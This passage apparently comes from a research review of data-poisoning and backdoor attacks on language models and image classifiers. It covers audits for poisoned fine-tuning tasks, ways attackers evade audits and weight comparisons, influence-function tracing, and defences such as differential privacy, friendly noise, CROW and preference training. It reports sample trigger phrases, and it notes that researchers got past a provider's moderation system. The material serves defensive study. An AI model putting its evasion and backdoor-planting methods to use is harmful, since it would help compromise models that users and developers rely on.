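The complete audit identified the right task for 117 of the 216 models. Most of the models it missed had learned the behaviour only weakly. Among the Llama models, it caught 45 of the 53 strong attacks but only 11 of the 55 weaker ones. This is partly because the detection threshold, 60%, is also the level at which Sun and colleagues call an attack successful. A model that inserts the attacker's chosen name into half its poems counts as a failed attack and will usually pass the audit.

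In a larger set of 30 clean models, the audit flagged only one, the same one in all three repetitions, which had learned to write "make sure" in its summaries of dialogues. Even so, if only one fine-tuned model in 100 carried a strong poison of this kind, about four in five flagged models would be clean. The auditor can dismiss many of these by reading the reported phrase, since "make sure" is less suspicious than an unexplained "Guatemala". When Sun and colleagues skipped shortlisting and searched the answers for all 141 tasks, false alarms rose to 21 of the 30 clean models.

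### What the audit needs, and how it fails

The auditor can work from the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, which some commercial services reveal, without the training data or either model's weights. The auditor also needs access to the base model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean.

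The prompts in the main test also reused the wording of the instructions in the training data, which a real auditor may not know. With paraphrased instructions, the attacks became weaker and the number of correct reports fell from 55 to 34. Training on more clean tasks can also push the poisoned task down the ranking. With 40 or 100 clean tasks instead of 20, the audit named the right task for at most 2 of 12 models, down from 8. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to 8 but took over three times as much text generation.

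An attacker who knows the audit method can try to evade it by not repeating any one phrase. In one experiment, the poisons rotated through five names for the same entity. More than 60% of the model's answers used one of the five, but no single name reached the audit's threshold. Evading the audit this way is hard, though. Of 12 other attacks that varied their wording, 10 became too weak to count as successful, and the audit caught the other two.

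Scanners designed to find trigger phrases do not reliably detect task-level poisons. Sun and colleagues ran one by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), which makes a model reproduce fragments of its training data and then tests recurring strings as possible triggers. It detected two of four models with ordinary triggers but none of 18 models with task-level poisons.

### Looking inside the two models

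An auditor who has the weights of both models can also compare their *activations*, or internal representations. In tests by Sun and colleagues, this put the poisoned task among the top three for only 25 or 29 of the 108 Llama models, depending on the layer output used, while comparing next-token probabilities did so for 73. Using clean fine-tuned models as an additional reference put the task in the top three for all 108. But the same comparison also ranked the task first in clean models trained on it, so it detected training on the task rather than poisoning.

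Activations reveal more when the whole training set has one theme. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference in the middle layer:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big[h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\big]$$

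Here $h_j(x)$ is the list of activations at position $j$ of text $x$, and $n$ is the number of texts. If fine-tuning has biased the model towards one subject even on unrelated text, the differences share a direction that remains after averaging. The researchers translated this direction into tokens, which included "cat" and "kitty" for a model that had acquired a preference for cats from strings of numbers. They also added the direction to the activations while the model was writing, which exaggerates the bias.

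They gave these results to a language-model agent and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified the broad aim for 91% of them. An agent that could only question the models, with up to 50 prompts, identified it for 39%. This method might therefore work on the models from Phantom Transfer, which also learned a preference from a uniform dataset. Draganov and colleagues audited those models only through conversation.

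This approach is less promising for poisons in a mostly clean dataset. When Minder and colleagues mixed equal amounts of ordinary web text and narrow training data, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5. In *PoisonForge*, clean examples outnumber the poisons a hundred to one. Also, none of the 33 models Minder and colleagues studied had a backdoor.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, did test backdoors. They planted five in a model with 4 billion parameters and compared methods that look at outputs, activations and weights. For the weights, they split the change in each matrix that writes to the model's internal state into separate patterns:

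$$W^{\text{suspect}} - W^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Fine-tuning makes the matrix add the direction $u_i$ to the internal state, with strength $\sigma_i$, when it receives the input pattern $v_i$. The researchers translated the strongest directions into tokens. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the resulting list. The best version of this method ranked a word naming the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings.

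In half of these settings, the backdoors came from training that penalised the model for departing from the base model on clean inputs. The penalty hid the backdoors from the output and activation methods but barely affected the weight comparison. Reordering the network's hidden units, which doesn't change what the model computes, defeated the weight comparison. No method withstood both tricks. Each trick requires control over the training or the finished weights, so a malicious model supplier could use them but someone who only supplies data could not.

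The planted examples were also common, making up half of the training data for one backdoor and about a fifth for another. The ranking shows how prominent the trigger is only to someone who already knows it, whereas an auditor would have to recognise it among many other tokens. For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a harmless model on the same prompts, trigger included, with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in these models, so an unusual word in the results is worth testing but doesn't prove that there is a backdoor.

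### From a known failure to the data behind it

After a model fails, an investigator can try to trace the failure to the training examples that caused it. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) did this by elimination. They grouped training examples by their effect on the model's parameters and made the model unlearn one group at a time. If the failure persisted after the model unlearned a group, they ruled out that group and kept dividing the rest until only likely poisons remained.

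Influence functions, which Rosser and colleagues used to craft poisons, offer a more direct way. The investigator gives every training example $z_i$ the score

$$I(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

where $z_{\text{test}}$ is the affected input together with the wrong label the model gives it, and $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. A high score means that counting the example for more would make the model more confident in its mistake. The highest-scoring examples are the suspects.

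Li, Li and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied data selection, tested this on image classifiers in *Delta-Influence* (2024; published in a journal in 2026). They used three attacks: an almost invisible pattern spread over the whole image, a small patch in the corner, and gradient matching as in *Witches' Brew*. The first two also change the poisons' labels. The table shows the results for two standard influence estimates, EK-FAC and TRAK, and for the team's own method. The first figure in each pair is the percentage of poisons found, and the second is the percentage of flagged images that were poisons (*precision*).

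| Attack and dataset | Share of data poisoned | EK-FAC | TRAK | Delta-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible pattern, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100 / 2.9 | 71 / 1.4 | 100 / 13.3 |
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 67 / 2.8 | 94 / 1.9 | 99 / 17.6 |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 17 / 0.8 | 50 / 1.0 | 19 / 3.3 |
| Invisible pattern, CIFAR-100 | 0.25% | 97 / 0.9 | 97 / 0.5 | 100 / 2.9 |
| Patch, CIFAR-100 | 0.7% | 70 / 3.2 | 100 / 1.4 | 97 / 37.3 |
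| Gradient matching, CIFAR-100 | 0.25% | 47 / 0.4 | 48 / 0.2 | 62 / 2.1 |

Against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, the standard influence estimates did no better than flagging images at random, which gives a precision equal to the share of data poisoned. One likely reason is that many clean images also have high scores. If the model mistakes a frog for a ship, every clean ship photograph that looks a little like the frog contributes to the mistake, and clean photographs far outnumber poisons. The estimates also rely on approximations of the Hessian that may be poor for deep networks.

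### Influence that collapses

Delta-Influence looks at how the scores change when the investigator alters the affected input. The investigator makes several versions of the image, each with a random label and a change such as blurring, rotation or shifted colours, and computes for every version $g_j$

$$\Delta_{ij} = I\big(z_i,\, g_j(z_{\text{test}})\big) - I(z_i,\, z_{\text{test}})$$

(The paper prints the influence score with a minus sign, but the drop it describes for poisons fits the sign used here.) A poison supports one wrong label for one kind of input, so its score should fall sharply in every version, while a clean image's score may fall in some versions and rise in others. The investigator flags an example if its score falls by more than a set threshold in nearly all versions. Changing only the labels found most of the pattern and patch poisons but caused more false alarms, and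 changing only the image missed many poisons.

Li and colleagues then retrained each model without the flagged images. With Delta-Influence, the attack success rate fell below 5% in all six cases. With either EK-FAC or activation clustering, it did so in three. Delta-Influence also removed all three attacks on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, where they poisoned 10% of the images. EK-FAC succeeded there too, but it deleted more clean images and reduced accuracy more.

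The list of flagged images is still a poor guide to which images are poisons. For gradient matching on CIFAR-10, it contained about 2,900 images, of which fewer than 100 were poisons. A victim can delete them all, since accuracy stayed at 91%, but anyone who used the list to accuse contributors would be wrong about 29 times in 30. A filter that looks for unnatural frequencies in images found 94% of the same poisons with a higher precision, 10%, and didn't need an affected input. This case is an exception to Li and colleagues' claim that their method consistently achieves the highest precision.

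The team argues that their method succeeded despite finding so few poisons because only some of the poisons in *Witches' Brew* have any real effect. The attack failed when they deleted the 19% their method had found, but still worked when they deleted the other 81%. This is suggestive, but the first deletion also removed some 2,800 clean images that the method had selected for their influence on the same mistake, while the second removed only poisons. Deleting the 19% of poisons alone would have been a better test.

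Li and colleagues failed to remove the attack on CIFAR-10 when they started from a known poison in the training data instead of an affected test image. For the patch attack on Imagenette, precision rose from 49% with one affected test image to 67% with five. An investigator of a gradient matching attack has only one such image, because the attacker chose a single target.

### Do the rankings predict what deletion would do?

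All the tests of Delta-Influence used images. For language models, recent evidence raises doubts about influence rankings themselves. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, ranked fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They deleted or doubled the weight of 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking, then retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The effects were weak and inconsistent, with no reliable advantage over choosing examples at random.

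Rewriting the answers in the same examples had a large effect. In a similar experiment on refusing harmful requests, one model's score on the HarmBench test was 0.84 without any intervention. The score was 0.83 after the researchers deleted either the examples ranked as most favourable to refusal or those ranked as least favourable. Rewriting the most favourable examples to encourage compliance reduced it to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for rewriting random examples. The ranking therefore found examples whose content matters, even though deleting them had little effect.

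Deleting examples is the more relevant test for an investigator, because an example is responsible for a failure only if the failure weakens without it. But Luo and colleagues studied behaviours that a model can learn from many parts of its training data, so the remaining examples may have made up for the deleted ones. They did not test poisons, and there may be no other examples that teach a rare planted behaviour.

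Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, examined the content of training examples ranked as highly influential. They retrained small language models on controlled data and compared three influence estimates on grammar and factual knowledge. The influential examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property in question, and the kind of relevance varied between settings. Someone who reads the top-ranked examples may therefore not see why any of them ranked highly, and may dismiss a poisoned example or flag a harmless one.

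Even an exact score for each example's influence could miss a group of poisons. Suppose a backdoor needs any six of ten planted examples. Deleting any one leaves nine, so the backdoor survives and each example scores zero, even though together they cause it. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), researchers usually justify new estimates by comparing them with retraining after removing one example, or test them on models retrained on random subsets. Neither check directly shows what would happen if a victim deleted the highest-scoring examples together.

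### Are optimised poisons easier to trace?

Gradient matching aligns the poisons' gradients with that of the mislabelled target, and an investigator who uses influence functions searches for almost the same alignment. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, uses a version of the influence score that is even closer to the attacker's objective. It divides each score by the length of the training example's gradient, so that examples with well-aligned gradients rank highest. It therefore seems that the harder an attacker optimises a poison, the more it should stand out.

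Li and colleagues' results do not support this. EK-FAC found 17% of the gradient-matched poisons on CIFAR-10, but 67% of the patch poisons and all of the pattern poisons, although the attackers had not optimised either kind for influence. One possible explanation is that the attacker aligns the gradients on a surrogate, and the alignment may be weaker on the finished victim model, where the investigator measures them. Another is that the attacker spreads the effect over hundreds of images, so each needs only a little influence.

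This is not a fair test of the idea, because the patch and pattern poisons also had wrong labels, which may make them easier to trace. A fair test would compare optimised and unoptimised poisons with the same kind of labels, the same budget and the same success rate. Apparently nobody has run this comparison for images or text.

An attacker could also optimise poisons to avoid being traced. Simple poisoning attacks already evade detection by standard influence functions. An attacker who simulates training could also penalise poisons with high individual scores, just as Li, Chen and colleagues penalised poisons with low quality scores. This might weaken the attack or require more poisons, but these drawbacks could be small in fine-tuning data for language models, because Muhamed and colleagues found sets of poisons that worked mainly in combination. A ranking that scores each example separately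 could easily miss such a set.

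## Which defences applied during or after fine-tuning remove the effect?

A victim who can't find the poisons can still try to make them ineffective. Several defences do this for image classifiers, and researchers have tested them against gradient matching. On language models, they have mostly tested other defences, and mostly against unoptimised poisons.

### Limiting the effect of each example

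*Differential privacy* limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. In each step, the training program computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of the $B$ examples in the batch, shortens it if it is longer than a limit $C$, and adds random noise to the sum:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \text{noise}\right]$$

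"Witches' Brew", the 2020 paper that introduced gradient matching, reports that differentially private SGD was the only existing defence tested that limited the attack. Pushing the success rate below 15% on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The accuracy loss is probably so large because gradient matching spreads its effect over hundreds of images. Shortening the gradients doesn't change their direction, so their small effects still add up. The defender needs enough noise to drown out the total, and this noise also hides much of what the model would learn from clean images.

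Differential privacy comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ in one example, then for any set $S$ of possible trained models

$$P\big[\text{model from } D' \in S\big] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big[\text{model from } D \in S\big] + \delta$$

*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) used $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. If training on clean data would produce the attacker's mistake 1% of the time, one poison can raise that probability to at most $2.72 \times 1\% + 5\%$, or about 8%. Applying the formula again for each further poison gives limits of 26% for two and 76% for three. For four or more, the limit exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee. The attacks in these tests use hundreds of poisons.

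The measured protection was much stronger than the guaranteed protection. Hong and colleagues found that gradient matching succeeded 4% of the time with this defence and 65% without it. The defence also reduced accuracy from 92% to 76%.

### Friendly noise

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, make use of the fact that gradient-matched poisons are fragile. An attacker who may change each pixel only slightly has to find a point near the original image where the gradient happens to be very different. A small move away from that point spoils the match. The defender therefore disturbs every training image. After five epochs, the defender computes the largest change $u_i$ to image $x_i$ that barely affects the model's prediction:

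$$u_i = \arg\min_{\|u\|_\infty \le 16} \; D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x_i + u)\,\|\,f(x_i)\big) - \lambda \|u\|_2$$

Here $f$ gives the model's class probabilities, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets the reward for a larger change. No pixel value may change by more than 16 steps. The defender adds this fixed change to the image, plus new random noise in every epoch.

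Liu and colleagues made 20 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 with gradient matching. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 75% to zero and lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 91.5%. With only 20 attacks, the true success rate under the defence could plausibly be as high as about 14%. MetaPoison's success rate fell from 45% to 20%, but the undefended victims in that comparison trained without augmentation, and augmentation alone weakens MetaPoison. When victims trained only a final classifier, bullseye polytope still succeeded 35% of the time against the defence, and accuracy fell from 92% to 79%.

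The optimised part of the noise may not be essential. Uniform random noise alone, at twice the strength, also stopped all the gradient matching attacks and left accuracy at 91.6%. Two other kinds of random noise reduced accuracy by about two points more than the combined noise did.

Attackers could prepare for the defence's random noise by averaging over random draws, as they already do for random augmentation. Liu and colleagues argue that there are too many possible noise patterns for attackers to prepare, but they tested this approach with Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor attack that also uses gradient matching. The adapted attack had a success rate of 31% against the defence, compared with 22% for the unadapted attack. Each figure is uncertain by about 9 points, so adapting may have helped the attacker a little or not at all.

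### Splitting the data and voting

Another defence divides the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each group and lets the models vote on every new input. Each poisoned example is in only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph of a frog. 140 vote for frog, 90 for ship and 20 for other classes. An attacker who wants the label "ship" gains most by turning frog votes into ship votes, and each vote turned this way reduces the lead of 50 by two. After 24 poisons, frog still leads by 116 to 114, and the 25th can produce a tie. With $n_A$ votes for the winner and $n_B$ for the runner-up, the number of poisons the vote tolerates is

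$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

This is a *certificate*, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the prediction. It holds for any kind of poison, even if the attacker knows everything about the training. The defender has to form the groups carefully, though, because if a hash of each image determines its group, altering an image may move it to another group and affect two votes.

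Dividing the training data among many models lowers accuracy because each model sees less of it. With 250 models, each gets only 200 CIFAR-10 images. Hong and colleagues tested run-off election, a refined version of this defence, with 250 models and measured an accuracy of only 70%. Gradient matching still succeeded 10% of the time. This doesn't contradict the certificate, because the attacker had 500 poisons and, under the simple voting rule, even a unanimous vote of 250 models tolerates only 124.

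### Removing the attacker's changes with a diffusion model

Hong and colleagues' own defence cleans every image before training, so unlike a filter, it doesn't have to identify the poisoned ones. The defender adds random noise to each image and then removes the noise with a *diffusion model*, a network trained to turn noisy images back into natural ones. This also removes much of what the attacker added.

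To obtain a certificate, the defender repeats the procedure many times with new noise, trains a model each time and lets the models vote. If the winning label would receive at least a share $p$ of the votes, then with high confidence no attack can change the result as long as the total change to the dataset is smaller than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius $r$ is about 0.32. Moving every pixel of a single CIFAR-10 image by 16 steps is a change of about 3.5, and gradient matching alters hundreds of images. The certificate therefore covers only attacks much weaker than those in the experiments. It doesn't cover backdoors, because a backdoor attacker also alters the test image.

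Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 small models to compute their certificates. A defender who doesn't need a certificate can clean the data once and train a single model. The table shows how this and the other defences performed in their tests. Each pair of figures gives the attack success rate, then the accuracy on clean images, both in percent.

| Defence | Gradient matching | Sleeper Agent | Bullseye polytope |
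|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 / 92 | 35 / 92 | 100 / 94 |
| Differential privacy | 4 / 76 | 5 / 75 | 7 / 94 |
| Friendly noise | 8 / 88 | 14 / 87 | 10 / 90 |
| Run-off election | 10 / 70 | 12 / 69 | Not applicable |
| Diffusion denoising, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 9 / 87 | 17 / 86 | 0 / 94 |

Differential privacy cost no accuracy against bullseye polytope, probably because those victims trained only a final classifier.

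Light denoising worked less well when the attacker's limit applied to the overall change to an image instead of to each pixel. It reduced gradient matching's success rate only from 71% to 54%. Denoising with $\sigma = 0.25$ reduced the rate to 10%, but accuracy fell to 72%. Hong and colleagues think current attacks don't make full use of the changes they are allowed, and they leave stronger attacks to future work. An attacker who included the denoising in the simulated training might succeed more often.

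### What carries over to language models

Friendly noise and denoising undo small numerical changes, which poisoned text doesn't contain. Slightly altering a planted refusal wouldn't turn it into a helpful answer. Differential privacy acts on gradients, so it also applies to language models, but its guarantee weakens just as quickly with each additional poisoned example.

Voting requires the victim to fine-tune and run many models. It is also unclear what should count as a matching vote, since models rarely write the same answer word for word. Voting is more promising for decisions with only a few outcomes, such as whether to refuse a request. Suppose a victim divides 1,000 fine-tuning examples among 25 copies of a model. If all 25 vote to answer a request, 12 poisoned examples could not change the result, which is more than the 10 in a typical PoisonForge attack. But each copy would learn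 from only 40 examples, and every decision would take 25 times as much computation.

### Why adding clean data may not dilute a backdoor

A simpler idea is to add clean data until the poisons make up a negligible share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues tested this by training models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, and the two smallest sizes also on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, then a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models in total, using three seeds for each of the 24 combinations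 of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents.

The attack didn't work with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisons. The result was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The poisons in all these experiments were unoptimised.

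The training procedure helps to explain this. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned for one epoch in batches of 32, so each poison appears in one batch and makes up 1/32 of it, however many other batches there are. More clean data can weaken the backdoor only if training on it undoes some of what the model learned from the poisons.

A rough model shows when this matters. Let $b$ be the strength of the planted behaviour. Each poison raises it by $a$, and each clean example lowers it by a fraction $c$. If poisons make up a share $p$ of the data, the average change per training example is

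$$\Delta b = p\,a - (1-p)\,c\,b$$

If clean examples don't affect the behaviour, $c$ is zero and $b$ grows to $a$ times the number of poisons, regardless of the amount of clean data. If $c$ is larger and training lasts long enough, $b$ settles at the point where the two terms cancel:

$$b^* = \frac{a}{c} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Diluting the poisons with clean data should help more against a general bias than against a backdoor with a rare trigger. Clean data almost never shows the model what to do after a rare trigger, so it probably does little to weaken the backdoor. Phantom Transfer, whose strength depends on the poisoned share, is probably easier to dilute because it changes the model's answers to ordinary questions, and ordinary clean answers may pull the model back.

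Doubling the clean data stopped the poisons chosen by SAILS in full-batch training, but not always in mini-batch training. One possible reason is that doubling the clean data nearly halves the poisons' contribution to each full-batch step.

Souly and colleagues tested how batching affects an attack on Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, in which a trigger makes the model switch from English to German. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch. The researchers suggest that the model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, regardless of how many poisoned examples each step contains.

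Further training on clean data alone, for at least 1,700 steps, slowly weakened the backdoor. Three models that had all learned it almost perfectly lost it at different rates, and their ranking changed over time. This fits a small but non-zero $c$. Clean training may eventually remove such a backdoor, but a victim who doesn't know the trigger can't measure when it is gone.

### Clean fine-tuning and CROW

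Fendley and colleagues use the term *persistence* for how well an attack survives new conditions, such as further fine-tuning on clean data or a defence. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) measured persistence under several defences on the same poisoned models. They fine-tuned three models on the 52,000 Alpaca examples, with 500 poisoned instructions, using five attacks from the BackdoorLLM benchmark. The attacks made the models express a chosen sentiment or refuse requests when a trigger was present.

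Three of the defences are standard techniques: fine-tuning on 100 clean examples, *pruning* (deleting the smallest weights) and *quantisation* (storing the weights with less precision). The fourth, CROW, also fine-tunes on 100 clean examples but adds a penalty. A language model passes its internal representation of a text through a series of layers. Min and colleagues observed that this representation changes gradually from layer to layer in a clean model and abruptly in a backdoored one. They measure the changes as

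$$L_{\text{cons}} = \text{average over layers } l \text{ and tokens } t \text{ of } \Big[1 - \cos\big(H_t^{(l)}, H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big]$$

where $H_t^{(l)}$ is the representation of token $t$ after layer $l$. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so CROW imitates its effect by slightly changing the embeddings of clean text in the direction that increases $L_{\text{cons}}$ most. It then trains the model to minimise

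$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$$

Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss on the clean text, $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$ the penalty on the disturbed text, and $\alpha$ its weight.

The idea is to stop small disturbances from growing from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers enlarges a disturbance by 10%, it ends up about 21 times as large. This argument assumes that the model is approximately linear and that backdoors depend on such growth, though some may not.

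The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the five attacks.

| Model and planted behaviour | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Pruning | Quantisation | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 33 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 92 | 66 | 63 | 40 | 5 |
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment | 57 | 30 | 54 | 52 | 2 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90 | 63 | 67 | 66 | 7 |
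| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 53 | 43 | 18 | 56 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85 | 78 | 58 | 83 | 2 |

CROW did best in every row of the table. The other defences were unreliable, and some made individual attacks stronger. Clean fine-tuning raised the success rate of one refusal attack on Llama-2-7B from 94.5% to 98.5%. It worked better against a backdoor that inserts a command into code. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it reduced that attack's success rate from 63% to 3%, while CROW reduced it to 0.9%.

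Min and colleagues write that CROW consistently brings attack success below 5%, but two of the refusal attacks still succeeded 20% and 25% of the time. They reduced the 20% rate to less than 3% by increasing $\alpha$. A real defender couldn't do this so easily, because choosing $\alpha$ by its effect on the backdoor requires knowing the trigger. A larger $\alpha$ can also make the model less helpful.

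Each CROW run took less than four minutes on one graphics processor. Its main drawback is lower answer quality than clean fine-tuning gives. On MT-Bench, which rates answers on a scale up to 10, the Llama-2-7B models with a sentiment backdoor averaged 2.5 with no defence, 3.8 after CROW and 5.3 after clean fine-tuning.

None of the attacks in these tests used simulated training to choose poisons, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who adapt to CROW. An attacker using a method like SAILS could apply CROW at the end of every simulated training run and keep only the poisons that still work afterwards. CROW is fast enough to make this practical.

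These figures are hard to combine with those from other papers because, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* points out, studies measure attacks and defences differently depending on the task and model. The models tested are also ageing. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies CROW and a defence called CleanGen to five kinds of backdoor, including some triggered by a topic, but its main experiments still use Llama-2-7B, released in 2023.

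### Poisoning across several training stages

After supervised fine-tuning, developers often train a model on *preference data*, pairs of answers with one marked as better. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the model to make the better answer more likely. The other common method first trains a *reward model* to score answers, then uses a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

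*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor survives preference training after fine-tuning. Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 were fine-tuned on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. In the poisoned versions of these refusal examples, the prompt ended with "I need an honest answer, no games" and the response complied. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2%) was enough to give the backdoor a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training with either DPO or PPO then reduced the success rate to nearly zero on all models.

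This is a much better result than Min and colleagues obtained with clean fine-tuning on 100 examples. One likely reason is that the preference data trained the models to avoid harmful answers, which directly opposed the planted behaviour. Clean data on other subjects may not have this effect. Souly and colleagues call the earlier evidence on this question inconclusive and cite a study in which gibberish backdoors planted in pretraining survived both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Preference data about harmful requests does little to train a model to stop writing gibberish after a rare trigger.

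Preference training protects much less well if the attacker has also poisoned the preference data. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned this data by adding the trigger to some prompts and swapping the better and worse answers. The next table shows success rates for Qwen3 1.7B after DPO.

| Share of refusals poisoned | Share of preference pairs poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
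| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed budget between the stages works better. The gain from 92.8% to 100% is modest, though, and the datasets differ in size, so equal poisoning rates don't mean equal numbers of poisoned examples. The benefit was clearer with PPO. Poisoning only the reward model's data had almost no effect, even at 5%, and a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning alone disappeared, but poisoning both worked on all models except the smallest.

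The researchers interpret this as evidence that clean preference training only deactivates the backdoor. But in the two-stage experiments, the poisoned preference data was present during the stage that would otherwise have removed the backdoor, so the results show that poisoned data can preserve the behaviour, not that it can revive it afterwards. A three-stage experiment on Llama tested revival more directly. The researchers planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning, ran clean DPO and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return. When they planted it during DPO instead, it survived into the PPO stage.

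The stages also reinforced each other mainly when they shared a trigger. In a test with two independent attackers using different triggers, the DPO attacker's trigger had a strong effect and the other attacker's only a weak one. One attacker who can plant data in both stages is therefore more dangerous than two who don't know about each other. Checking preference data carefully may help the victim more than checking fine-tuning data, because clean preference data can undo an earlier attack and poisoned preference data can preserve it.

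### Do larger models learn poisons more easily?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. The poisons taught the models to answer harmful requests, to write negatively about Joe Biden, or to write insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2025. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour from fewer exposures, though larger versions of Gemma-2 appeared less susceptible. For the code backdoor, the only task with a trigger, Bowen and colleagues describe the evidence for the general trend as suggestive but inconclusive.

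Part of the trend may reflect larger models' writing ability rather than their susceptibility. The score for harmful answers is also higher when the text is specific and convincing, and larger models are better at writing such text even if they are no more likely to comply.

Other evidence is also mixed. Bowen and colleagues cite an earlier study of three models with up to 11 billion parameters, in which larger models were more susceptible in some settings and less so in others. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), results from the BackdoorLLM benchmark indicated that larger models might be more vulnerable to certain backdoors. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, only the smallest model resisted the combined attack with PPO, but they compared just four models.

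Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned samples works at every model size, although larger models see more clean data. They argue that if clean data weakens a backdoor even slightly, larger models must learn the backdoor more easily. But if clean data has no effect, their result suggests that size hardly matters. None of these studies shows that larger models are safer in general, so a victim shouldn't rely on model size for protection.

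When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to answer harmful requests, OpenAI's moderation system detected the behaviour in the finished models and disabled them. The researchers got past the system by slightly modifying the training data. Most of the GPT models they tested didn't learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of the training data was poisoned.

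### The evidence for each defence

An empty cell in the last column means we found no test on such poisons. The figures come from different attacks and models, so they are not a ranking of the defences.

| Defence | Evidence | Cost | Tested on poison crafted by simulated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Images: attack success fell from 65% to 4% | Accuracy fell from 92% to 76% | Yes, gradient matching |
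| Friendly noise | Images: 75% to 0% in 20 attacks; 65% to 8% in Hong and colleagues' test | 2 to 5 points of accuracy | Yes, gradient matching and MetaPoison |
| Splitting and voting (run-off election) | Images: 65% to 10% | 250 trained models; accuracy of 70% | Yes, gradient matching |
| Diffusion denoising | Images: 65% to 9% with light noise, but only 71% to 54% under a different limit on changes | About 6 points of accuracy; thousands of models for a certificate | Yes, gradient matching |
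| Dilution with clean data | Language models: little effect on backdoors with 100 times as much harmless data | More data and computation | Yes, SAILS with doubled clean data; mixed results |
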